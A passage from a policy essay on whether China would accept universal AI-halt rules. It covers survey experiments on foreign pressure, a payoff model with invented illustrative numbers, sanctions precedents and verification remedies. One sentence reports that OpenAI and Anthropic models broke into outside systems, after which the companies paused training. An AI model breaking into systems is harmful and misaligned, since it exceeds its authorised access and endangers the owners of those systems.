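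The lack of a substitute also makes side payments harder. The Multilateral Fund could calculate and pay the cost of converting a foam factory, but nobody can put a credible price on superintelligence. In 1990 China could also ask for help as a poor country, whereas today many American politicians object even to selling it chips. Instead of money, a coalition would more plausibly offer computing power for permitted uses, as MIRI's draft suggests.

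The military stakes were small too. If China had stayed out of the ozone treaty, it would have damaged everyone's atmosphere but gained no power over the countries that joined. A country that stayed out of a halt and built superintelligence might gain enormous power over the members, if it could control what it had built. Members would be much less patient with a holdout than the ozone treaty's members were, and the holdout would have more reason to think they meant to weaken it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave up weapons, but few governments in the 1990s expected chemical weapons to decide which country would lead the world, while many people in Washington and Beijing expect AI to do so.

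Pfluger points out that every country eventually had to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals completely, so governments did not have to negotiate permanent shares, as they do with carbon emissions. A halt would be simpler in the same way, because no country would get a share of superintelligence. But the ozone treaty made its equal rule easier to accept by letting developing countries use the chemicals for ten more years. A halt coalition could give China extra time to register its chips or move them into monitored buildings, though not ten extra years to work towards superintelligence.

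## Survey experiments on who applies pressure and why

The missile sanctions, the ozone treaty and the carbon charge differed in too many ways to show whether China objected most to who applied the pressure, their reason for applying it or the cost. In a survey experiment, researchers can change one of these and keep the others the same. For example, one randomly chosen group could read that the United States has criticised China, while another reads the same text with the African Union as the critic. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the critic's identity must have caused the difference.

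### The same words from two critics

Gruffydd-Jones (2018) made this comparison in *Citizens and Condemnation*, with 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. One group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China, saying, "The Chinese government must improve the rights of women in China." A second group read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman, and a third read no criticism.

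The American criticism backfired. People who read it were about 6.6 percentage points less likely than those who read nothing to consider women's rights in China inadequate, and about 7.7 points less likely to be willing to sign a petition for improvements. The African Union's criticism had no effect. A difference this large between the effects of the two criticisms would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

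This is good evidence that the sender matters when the message stays the same. But the friendlier critic didn't persuade anyone either, so a neutral sender may avoid a backlash without winning support. A spokeswoman's remark also does China no material harm, whereas a halt coalition would withhold chips.

The backlash was strongest among people with the most national pride and people who distrusted American policy towards China. People who viewed America favourably reacted, if anything, more strongly, so general dislike of America does not explain the backlash. Gruffydd-Jones also interviewed 100 people in public places. Many thought the United States would make such comments only to attack China. Interviewees tended to believe the African Union was sincere but called it hypocritical, and hardly anyone gave it credit for being an international organisation. A halt coalition should therefore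 not expect the Chinese public to trust it just because it has many members.

Blaming the government rather than the people could also remove the backlash. Near the end of the survey, respondents who had read criticism learned that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government, not the Chinese people. When they answered the women's rights question again, the effect of the American criticism had disappeared. A coalition would find this hard to imitate because chip restrictions hurt companies and their customers as well as officials, and blaming China's leaders personally is a poor way to get them to sign a treaty.

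The African Union is also very different from the countries likely to lead a halt coalition. Two studies looked at sanctions imposed by governments more like those of Japan or the Netherlands. For *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?* (2017), Frye asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Russians in November 2016 how much they supported their leaders, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.52 among people who heard nothing about sanctions, 3.40 among those reminded of American sanctions, and 3.46 among those reminded of European ones. Neither reminder made a discernible difference, so there was no sign of a "rally around the flag", a rise in support for a government under foreign pressure. It also didn't seem to matter who had imposed the sanctions. Russians may have seen America and Europe as one camp, and Chinese people could see America and its chipmaking allies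 the same way.

Israelis reacted more strongly when the European Union decided in 2015 to label goods made in the West Bank, a much milder measure than a trade ban. *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (Grossman, Manekin and Margalit, 2018) found that the decision increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility towards Europe. The researchers then ran an experiment that varied the sanction and the country imposing it. Israelis were likely to support concessions only if a country they saw as a key strategic ally imposed a complete boycott, which the researchers consider extremely unlikely.

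That result suggests that a friendly sender can achieve more than a neutral one, but only when the penalty is very heavy. China does not depend on any member of a likely coalition the way Israel depends on the United States for its security. The more relevant countries for China may be the developing ones whose disapproval seems to have hurt it during the nuclear test ban talks.

### The reason, with the sender held fixed

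In January 2017, Frye surveyed another 1,600 Russians, varying the reason for a sanction while keeping the sender the same. On a five-point scale, support for the government averaged 3.59 without a reminder of American sanctions and 3.71 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Support rose to 3.95 when the reminder added that Washington had imposed the sanctions over the annexation of Crimea. That is 0.36 points higher than with no reminder, though Frye calls it a 36-percentage-point increase. He concludes in the published version of the research, *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, that Russians reacted more to the reason than to the sanctions themselves.

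The reason given for pressure can therefore matter a good deal, though not in the way supporters of common rules would hope. Frye reminded Russians of what their own country had done, which most of them were proud of, without telling them what the Americans feared or wanted. If Chinese people are proud of their AI companies, a coalition that justifies its penalties by pointing to China's most advanced models could provoke the same reaction, even if its fear of superintelligence is sincere.

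Some subjects also provoke less defensiveness than others. In 2016, Chinese people interviewed in person were defensive about American criticism of women's rights and ivory use in China, but not about criticism of its environmental record. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, suggests that backlash is less likely on subjects such as air pollution, which have not become tied to national identity. AI safety might once have been such a subject, but chips surely are not after four years of controls, and a halt coalition would have to discuss both.

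None of these experiments compares a safety reason with a security reason. The closest one on technology is *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, in which researchers reminded Chinese internet users either of the AI competition with America or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share their data. This may mean people will give up some privacy to help their country compete, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have felt differently about sanctions meant to prevent a catastrophe.

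Frye's surveys also provide weak evidence that resentment of a sanction can fade quickly once people expect it to end. Reminding Russians of the sanctions in 2016 lowered their rating of the United States from 2.10 to 1.92. In January 2017, one group heard instead that many experts expected Donald Trump to weaken the sanctions once he took office. This group rated the United States higher than people who heard nothing did, apparently by 0.31 of a point. But these Russians expected relief without having to give anything up, which is a much better offer than a halt coalition would make. The message also mentioned a new president, and some of the difference may have come from hopes about him.

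### One target among many

Supporters of common rules expect China to mind pressure less if it is not singled out. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, tested part of this idea in China with three online experiments between 2019 and 2021. Each experiment asked about 3,000 people whether China should raise or lower its trade barriers, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher numbers meant more open trade.

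In the second experiment, in the summer of 2019, one group read that the United States had raised tariffs on all its major trading partners. This lowered their support for open trade by 0.7 points compared with people who read nothing about tariffs. Another group read that the United States had raised tariffs on China more than on anyone else and had cancelled increases for other countries. Both statements were true. Support was only 0.14 points lower in the group that read about China being singled out than in the first group, a difference that could be due to chance.

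Singling China out may still make a difference despite this result. Working back from the published figures, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about a third of a point, half the size of the main effect. In both versions, Washington was also protecting its own producers at other countries' expense. That makes the comparison more relevant to the June 2026 order that cut all foreigners off from two Anthropic models than to a rule that would also stop American companies. It suggests that adding more targets does little, but it doesn't cover cases where the enforcer accepts the same limit.

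Reminders of international rules raised support for open trade. A third group read about tariffs on all trading partners and also that countries raising their own tariffs in return would break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Their support for open trade was 0.4 points higher than that of people who read only about the tariffs, which reversed more than half of the drop caused by reading about them. In the first experiment, in April 2019, reminding people that China belonged to the WTO raised support by a quarter of a point. This is some evidence that Chinese people will accept restraint for the sake of rules their country has agreed to. However, China joined the WTO voluntarily, while a halt coalition would be asking it to respect rules it had so far refused.

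American pressure also made people less cooperative towards countries that had not applied it. Steinberg and Tan estimate that the wish to hit back at the United States explains only a small part of the fall in support for open trade. The rest was a general turn away from trade with any country. In parallel experiments on technology, people who read about American restrictions on high-technology products became much less likely to favour cooperation with foreign firms. A coalition of middle powers might therefore face some of the resentment that American chip controls have caused, even if it had no part in them.

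### Pressure on leaders to respond

Foreign pressure can also make it harder for leaders to compromise, even when it doesn't make them more popular. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studied this in China with two survey experiments and a comparison based on real American naval patrols in the South China Sea. When people saw a foreign act as a provocation, they disapproved of leaders who failed to respond firmly, but the study did not find that they automatically rallied behind the government. In separate experiments, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found that threats can make people in the threatened country more determined to resist, apparently because they care about honour, revenge and reputation.

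This makes publicity a problem for a halt coalition. The middle-powers plan's public list of red lines and penalties could provoke Chinese nationalists, and the Chinese government would look as if it had given in if it signed soon afterwards.

Chinese leaders have ways to limit public disapproval when they hold back or make concessions. Weiss's *Public Opinion and Escalation in the East and South China Sea* reports that Chinese internet users in two national experiments approved when their government talked tough over disputed seas, even when it did nothing afterwards. Angry statements about a coalition could thus be an easy substitute for retaliation, or even deflect criticism if China joined. Quek and Johnston's *Can China Back Down?* describes a 2015 experiment that presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict with Japan and tested several ways of defending a decision to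 back down. Those that might reduce public opposition included accepting United Nations mediation, appealing to China's peaceful identity, and pointing out how conflict would harm its development.

Beijing already wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and this experiment suggests that a coalition could benefit from that preference too. Chinese leaders might find it easier to defend accepting the final terms if they came from a UN negotiation. However, the dispute with Japan was over territory, and people may care less about training runs than about territory.

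### From survey answers to Chinese policy

Chinese respondents may hide what they think. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* lists self-censorship and a closed media environment among the difficulties of surveying them. This distorts experiments less than ordinary polls, because if everyone exaggerates their loyalty by the same amount, the difference between two groups stays the same. But if reading about America makes people more careful about what they tell a stranger, their caution will look like backlash.

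Most of these Chinese surveys also recruited respondents online, and such respondents tend to be younger and better educated than the general population. Weiss found in five other surveys that internet users and members of the elite were more hawkish than ordinary citizens. Online experiments may therefore exaggerate how angry the wider public would be, but they may give a somewhat better idea of how officials would react.

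A more serious problem is that researchers make people read things they might never have seen. Gruffydd-Jones tested this in June 2021 by asking 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three articles they wanted to read, then assigning them one at random. About a third picked an article about American criticism of China's response to COVID-19, and reading it had almost no effect on them. Among people who had preferred something else, who were more nationalist on average, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 percentage points and with local government by 4.8.

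More surprisingly, the same article made these reluctant readers 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries, including one by the UN, into how the Chinese authorities had handled the outbreak. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that they may have wanted to prove the critics wrong. Perhaps some Chinese people who resented an accusation about AI would likewise welcome inspectors who could clear their country's name, though their government might still refuse to let the inspectors in.

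State media largely decide which criticism reaches people who are not looking for it. For his earlier study, Gruffydd-Jones collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011, and found 228 of them in *People's Daily*. The newspaper was more than twice as likely to report American pressure as pressure from other Western sources, and hardly ever reported pressure from non-Western countries. In the four weeks after a clash between China and the United States, it reported about five times as much American criticism as usual. Chinese media presented even European-led UN resolutions against China as American plots. Wang and Hsu (2025) describe the same tactic in Chinese propaganda about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which exaggerated the main adversary's role.

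So even a coalition without the United States could look American to most Chinese people. It might do best if Beijing wanted to negotiate and kept the pressure out of the news. If American companies broke limits that their government was enforcing on others, Beijing could easily use that as propaganda. In other experiments, Gruffydd-Jones found that news of racial discrimination in America gave the Chinese government a substantial propaganda benefit.

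Foreign pressure also provokes reactions outside artificial surveys. When President Obama met the Dalai Lama in 2011, Chinese people became more likely to believe that their country was democratic, according to *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China*. But the effect of public feeling on technology policy is much less certain. Steinberg and Tan point out that Beijing asked for the public's views on American tariff threats in 2018 and later cited public opinion to justify retaliating. The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China’s International Relations Discourse* describes a long-running debate over whether popular nationalism drives Chinese foreign policy or is manufactured by the government.

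The Chinese government has responded to chip controls differently from how the public says it wants. China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade with* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents most favoured answering new American tariffs or export sanctions by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. They ranked this above investing in China's own semiconductor industry even as a response to chip controls. Beijing has instead protected that industry by turning away American chips, and it left its ban on other mineral exports suspended after the November remote-access rule. Since the government can ignore popular demand for retaliation, it can probably also join an unpopular agreement if it wants to.

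### The missing experiment

A fairly simple experiment could test the main disagreement about common rules. Every respondent would read that the United States was withholding advanced chips from China. Half would be told the reason was fear of losing control of superintelligence, and the other half that it was to protect US national security. Within each half, some people would read that China could end the restrictions and become a full member of an agreement by meeting published conditions, and others that no such offer existed. The made-up results below show each of the four groups' average hostility towards the United States, from 0 to 10.

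| | Security reason | Safety reason |
|---|---|---|
| No path to membership | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Path to membership | 6.2 | 5.0 |

In this example, changing the reason from security to safety lowers hostility by only 0.2 on its own. Offering a path to membership lowers it by 0.8 when the reason is security and by 1.8 when the reason is safety. People seem to resent the pressure least when the reason and the offer fit together. If the real numbers looked like this, they would support advocates of a halt who want to combine a safety reason with a path to membership, as well as critics who say a new justification alone is not enough.

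A fifth group would read the version with a safety reason and a path to membership, but a coalition of middle powers would impose the same penalty instead of the United States. Comparing this group with the one that read the American version would show how much it matters who imposes the penalty. If hostility fell from 5.0 to 3.0, that would matter more than either the safety reason or the offer of membership.

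The accounts would have to match in everything but the reason given for the penalty. Each should state whether the countries imposing it had accepted the same limit on their own AI. Otherwise respondents who read that the reason was safety might assume that they had, and researchers would mistake the effect of a shared limit for the effect of the stated reason. Researchers should also ask respondents what they thought those countries really wanted.

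Besides measuring hostility, researchers could ask respondents whether China should retaliate, whether it should spend more on its own chips, and whether they would think less of leaders who signed an agreement. The last question matters because an angry public might still accept an agreement once its government had defended it.

The experiment would need roughly 1,500 people in each of the four main groups to have a good chance of detecting that a path to membership helped 0.3 of a point more with one reason than with the other. This assumes that answers would vary about as much as they did in Steinberg and Tan's surveys. The experiment would also need a subject that Chinese survey companies were willing to ask about. Gruffydd-Jones chose women's rights partly because more sensitive human rights questions were off limits, but Steinberg and Tan were able to ask about American technology restrictions.

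A smaller version with Chinese technology advisers and arms control specialists would be useful, because they have more influence than the public over any decision to join. It would also help to have respondents read a short commentary in the style of Global Times that calls the middle powers a front for Washington. If the coalition's advantage then vanished, choosing a better sender would help only as long as Chinese state media refrained from such attacks.

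## What would make the offer of membership believable

An offer of membership can change China's choice only if Beijing expects it to be honoured. Chinese leaders would ask whether the penalties would stop once China joined, and whether the United States would observe the same limits itself. American conduct gives them reasons to doubt both, though the record on lifting penalties is mixed.

### The promise inside a threat

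In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that someone who says "One more step and I shoot" also implies "And if you stop I won't." If he means to shoot in any case, his victim has no reason to stop. Schelling thought this kind of promise was harder to make when a state wanted to force a rival to act than when it wanted to deter one. A rival told to move back a mile has to believe that no demand for a second mile will follow, and probably only a long record of kept promises can show that. A halt coalition would face this harder version, because it would be telling China to stop something China is already doing.

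Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power makes a state's threats more credible but its promises less credible. A strong state can easily carry out a threat, but it can just as easily make new demands after the target has given in. It therefore needs a reputation for restraint, built on a record of leaving alone the countries that complied. In one of their examples, Mao dismissed Washington's promises of restraint after American forces in Korea crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950, and he concluded that war was coming whatever he did.

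An experiment in March 2018 tested the idea on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. Some people read that China had military superiority in the region, others that America did. Some read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

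Chinese superiority raised people's belief in the threat by about 0.45 on a five-point scale, but lowered by about 0.2 their belief that China would leave American forces alone after a concession. A record of restraint raised the second belief by about 0.35 without weakening belief in the threat, and made people about 13% less willing to resist.

On balance, Chinese power still made Americans more willing to give in. But these respondents started out unsure whether China would act. Cebul and colleagues suggest that when a target already believes the threat, more power may add little to it and mostly damage the promise. China is closer to that situation, since nobody in Beijing doubts that Washington will withhold chips. The study can't show how large the effect would be for Chinese officials.

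In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. He cites counts in which American threats succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the method. He also found 13 times as many threats as assurances in American national security strategies since 1987.

In his account, even a sincere government can end up punishing a country that complied. It may have tied one penalty to several demands, so meeting one demand brings no relief. Allies, legislators or a later government may keep the penalty in place. By complying, the target may also reveal something that provokes a new demand.

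South Africa's leaders met the first of these difficulties in the 1980s, when they saw that giving up their secret nuclear weapons programme would not end economic sanctions. The sanctions also punished apartheid, so they kept the programme. Saddam Hussein told his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

The chip controls have the same weakness. American officials have used them to slow China's military, to limit its AI companies and to protect an American lead. If China stopped work towards superintelligence, that would serve at most one of those purposes, and officials who cared about the others would want to keep the controls.

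### A model of China's choice

A short calculation shows how much China's decision depends on whether it believes the offer. If China stays out, it keeps the value of continuing its most advanced AI work alone (B) but suffers all the harm from the pressure (C), so its net benefit is B − C.

If China joins, there is a chance p that the pressure ends, so it should expect a remaining cost of (1 − p)C. There is a chance r that the United States keeps the limits too, in which case China gains S, the safety of a joint halt. Otherwise only China has stopped, and it loses L. Its leaders also pay K, the domestic cost of appearing to yield. The payoff from joining is therefore:

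rS − (1 − r)L − (1 − p)C − K

China should join if this is greater than B − C. Adding C to both sides and moving the losses to the right gives:

pC + rS > B + (1 − r)L + K

The left side is what China can expect to gain by joining, and the right side is what it gives up or risks. The table uses invented values of C = 6, S = 6, B = 5 and L = 8.

| Offer | p | r | K | Gains | Costs | Does China join? |
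|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.2 | 14.2 | No |
| The same pressure with a safety label | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.4 | 12.4 | No |
| An offer that Beijing believes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10.8 | 6.8 | Yes |
| Relief believed, American restraint doubted | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 8.4 | 10 | No |

A new label makes yielding less humiliating and the offer slightly more believable, but Beijing would still lose about five times what it gains. In the last row, Beijing is nearly certain that the penalties would end but still refuses, because it sees only an even chance that the United States would keep the limits. With p at 0.9 and K at 1, r would have to be above about 0.61 for Beijing to accept.

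American restraint matters more than relief here because it both raises the gains and lowers the costs. Raising r by 0.1 adds 0.6 to the gains and takes 0.8 off the costs, while raising p by 0.1 only adds 0.6 to the gains. The same would be true whenever S and L together exceed C.

Pressing harder instead might not work, because of the assurance dilemma. If the coalition doubled C to 12 and p stayed at 0.9, the gains in the last row would rise to 13.8 and China would join. But if the harsher penalties convinced Beijing that the coalition wanted to cripple it, and p fell to 0.5, the gains would be 9, still short of the 10 that China would give up or risk.

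The model treats China as one person making one decision, and doesn't let it sign and cheat, or leave once it catches the United States cheating. It keeps C fixed, although the pressure will hurt less as China makes more of its own chips. It treats p and r as unrelated, although a Washington that broke one promise would probably break the other. B would also be lower, perhaps negative, for a government that thought superintelligence might kill everyone. Apart from K, the model has no term for resentment, so although it can predict when China would sign, it can't predict how much China would resent signing.

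### Iran, Libya and the blacklists

The Iran nuclear deal is the most damaging precedent for the claim that China would resent pressure to join universal AI safety rules less than it resents containment. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration had worked hard to make its promise of relief believable. As Pauly describes, it separated the nuclear dispute from its complaints about Iranian missiles and foreign policy, and it shaped a law that limited how far Congress could interfere with the relief. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew and restored the sanctions, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits.

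China was a party to the Iran nuclear deal, so its diplomats saw from the inside how the United States broke its promise in 2018. In November 2026, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, Trump told reporters, "We're trying to end the war in Iran." The broken promise does not by itself explain the war, but a Chinese official would not be reassured by what happened to the last country that traded a strategic programme for American sanctions relief.

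Sanctions relief can fail even when a country does what it promised. In 2023 Iran released five American detainees, and Washington let $6 billion of Iranian oil money move from South Korean banks to Qatar, which would oversee its use. Before Iran had used any of the money, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly lead Washington to withhold the benefits of an AI agreement, even if China had kept its limits on training.

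In 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed with the United States and Britain to give up his nuclear programme, and eight years later American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him. Throughout the negotiations he had feared that the two countries meant to disarm him and attack anyway. Their negotiators kept out people who might wreck the talks. They also showed him what they had already learned about his purchases from a smuggling network, so that he would give away little by confessing.

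Cebul and colleagues say only that Washington "arguably" broke its word. The intervention was a response to Qaddafi's violence against an uprising, and the UN Security Council had authorised force, with China abstaining. The parallel is also loose, because China would keep its nuclear weapons during an AI halt and nobody could bomb its government out of office. Beijing might draw the narrower lesson that a promise about weapons did not protect Qaddafi when a different dispute arose.

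Yet Iran signed its deal four years after Qaddafi fell. Pauly explains that assurances don't have to be perfect, because a target will accept a greater risk of betrayal to escape a worse punishment. The bad precedents lower p but don't make agreement impossible.

American trade blacklists offer some evidence on the other side. BIS, the bureau that runs the chip controls, keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose use of American goods it could not check. In October 2022 it warned that it would move companies to a harsher list if their governments kept blocking the checks. China's Commerce Ministry began to cooperate, inspections went ahead, and in August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List, which the ministry welcomed. The process had a published condition, a deadline, inspections by Americans in China and then relief. It closely resembles a path to membership,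 though the stakes were far smaller than those of a halt.

Other removals were political bargains. In November 2023, Washington took a Chinese police forensic institute off its main trade blacklist to get help against fentanyl, although it had listed the institute over abuses in Xinjiang. So Beijing can get penalties lifted, but not always by meeting their official conditions.

Congress might stand in the way of a president's offer to China. In 2018 Trump agreed to lift a ban that had nearly shut down ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in return for a fine of $1 billion and new management. The Senate voted to keep the ban, and only a change to the final law saved the deal. A year earlier Congress had restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia.

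Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial talks, reports deep scepticism among Chinese analysts that American commitments would survive Congress or a change of president. Some also fear that China might make real concessions, and that a later administration might then use the same arrangements as evidence that China was "non-transparent" or "non-compliant". They would also have reason to doubt Trump in particular, since Cebul and colleagues cite his reputation for volatile foreign policy as an example of one that belongs to a leader rather than to his country.

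### American willingness to be bound

Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 would not encourage Beijing to assume a high r. He refused to put on the "brakes" in September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that, shortly before Xi's visit that month, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. In November he sounded more flexible. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America in "a deep second position" behind China.

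Ten days later, Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his term for AI. He added that "we won't allow that to happen", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). At the same summit, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety.

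Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a think tank that favours exploring a slowdown, notes that this could be read hopefully, since Chinese cooperation might remove the obstacle. It could equally be an excuse that the United States would keep making even if China cooperated.

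Strictly, though, r is the chance that the United States would keep limits it had already accepted. An American government that signed a halt would have changed its mind about AI and would have its own reasons to comply. Trump's speeches are therefore better evidence about whether Washington would make the offer than about whether it would honour it. But a halt might have to last for decades, and a later president might think about AI as Trump does now.

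Opinion could also move the other way. Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari calling on lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. The article doesn't show how many of her colleagues agree.

The voluntary accord that Trump signed with six technology companies on 29 September is weak evidence of restraint. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these limits how powerful a model may be, and a company could abandon all of them without breaking the law.

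Washington has restricted its own companies more than its rhetoric suggests. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, nominally voluntary licensing system under which the government took two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of another. The system exempts Chinese open models, so American ones currently face tighter US rules. The think tank concludes that the United States has mostly met a Chinese demand that US rules bind American companies too. But Beijing can't check rules that Washington keeps secret, and these rules cover how models are released, not how they are trained.

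The companies' own pauses come closer to a halt. After their models broke into outside systems, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training new ones, then largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. This shows that a leading American company can stop when it is frightened enough, but also that each company decides for itself when to start again.

Given all this evidence, a Chinese analyst would have trouble defending an r much above one half. With r at one half and the invented numbers, China would refuse even if it were certain that the pressure would end.

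### Six remedies and their weak points

The most direct remedy is for the United States to accept limits first. As Pauly recalls in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, the psychologist Charles Osgood made a similar proposal for the Cold War in 1962, in which one side would take a modest step to reduce tension and invite the other to match it. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts already ask why a country so worried about frontier AI doesn't begin by restraining itself. An American limit would raise r and let Chinese leaders say they were reciprocating rather than yielding.

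If the United States stopped first, China might prefer to overtake it, which would raise B in the model. If B rose from 5 to 9, even the offer that Beijing believes would only break even, at 10.8 on each side. A short first step would limit the danger. If the American lead is about six months, a three-month pause would risk roughly half of it, though Beijing might not be very impressed by a sacrifice that small. Both countries' limits could instead start on the same day, which would protect each from stopping alone but let either delay the start indefinitely.

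A coalition of middle powers would especially need such a clause. Its promise to lift penalties might be easier to believe, because a weaker coalition is less able to make new demands later. But it could not promise that the United States would stop. China might also doubt the coalition's independence. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that on 15 November, Japan, South Korea, Britain and six other countries signed a declaration with Washington on protecting sensitive technology.

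Published entry terms would help raise p, particularly if they stated which penalties depended on AI limits and which did not. Pauly calls this disentangling demands. The coalition might say, for example, that it would end its restrictions on chips for monitored civilian data centres when China joined, but keep its ban on sales to the army. Beijing would then know what joining would and would not change. The terms would also have to guarantee admission, since China applied to one supplier club, the missile regime, and was not admitted.

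Critics in Washington would object that a chip in a civilian data centre can still serve the army. If they won the argument, the exceptions might leave little of the offer. Publishing the offer may not be enough to bind anyone to it. Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, model leaders who lose support at home if they break a public assurance, but an American president who broke a promise to China might well gain support.

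Lifting penalties automatically would take the decision away from politicians. The penalties would lapse once inspectors certified that China had met the terms, unless members voted that it was in breach. The Iran deal initially worked somewhat like this. Its main sanctions relief began in January 2016, when the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps. But an automatic rule can only end existing penalties. It did not stop Trump from reimposing sanctions in 2018, and it would not stop a future Congress from passing new ones on other grounds. The refrozen money in Qatar suggests that even a third party holding the reward may give in to pressure.

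If China helped to draft the agreement, it could write in its own protections, such as a right to suspend its limits if members restored the penalties. Its leaders could also defend the result more easily at home. China joined the ozone treaty after helping to negotiate a fund that paid for compliance. But joint drafting would take time, which advocates of a halt believe is short, and a government that wanted to delay could dispute each clause. The American and Chinese governments would also need identical wording for training limits. Even when they announced their AI talks in September, each published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue".

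A joint draft by the two superpowers might cause China another problem. Geopolitechs reports concern that a "G2" arrangement would undercut China's claim to speak for developing countries. Endorsement by the United Nations would address that concern and make joining look less like surrender, but it would do little for p or r. The Security Council endorsed the Iran deal unanimously, and the United States left it anyway. In the model, cutting K from 1 to 0 would lower the costs in the last row from 10 to 9, still more than the gains of 8.4. Washington could also veto a resolution, and probably would under a president who rejects "globalist regulation".

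Verification could do more, because it would limit the harm to China if the United States broke its promise. If China could see quickly that American companies had resumed training, it could resume too before falling far behind. If this halved L from 8 to 4, the costs in the last row would fall to 8 and China would narrowly join, even though it still saw only an even chance that the United States would comply. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let each superpower gather its own evidence about the other, and would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips.

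That access is also the main objection. Geopolitechs reports that Beijing would probably treat deep inspection of models, including their weights and code, as crossing a red line, because joint testing could become a channel for spying. American officials have given it some cause for suspicion. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, who defended talks partly because they help Washington to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A complete register of Chinese data centres could serve that purpose far better than talks, and it might also expose smuggled chips and give Washington grounds for new penalties.

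The coalition could reduce this last fear by borrowing from the Libyan talks. It could show China in private what it already knew about Chinese chip stocks, and promise an amnesty for any that China declared. Inspectors could also count chips and check whether they were training new models or running old ones, without examining the models. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually do much of this counting and checking. Both sides would have to trust the devices, and American companies design most of the chips, so Chinese engineers would need to help build and test the devices. Chinese inspectors would also need the same access to data centres in Texas and Virginia that American inspectors had in China. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information, which would worry Congress at least as much as the Chinese government.
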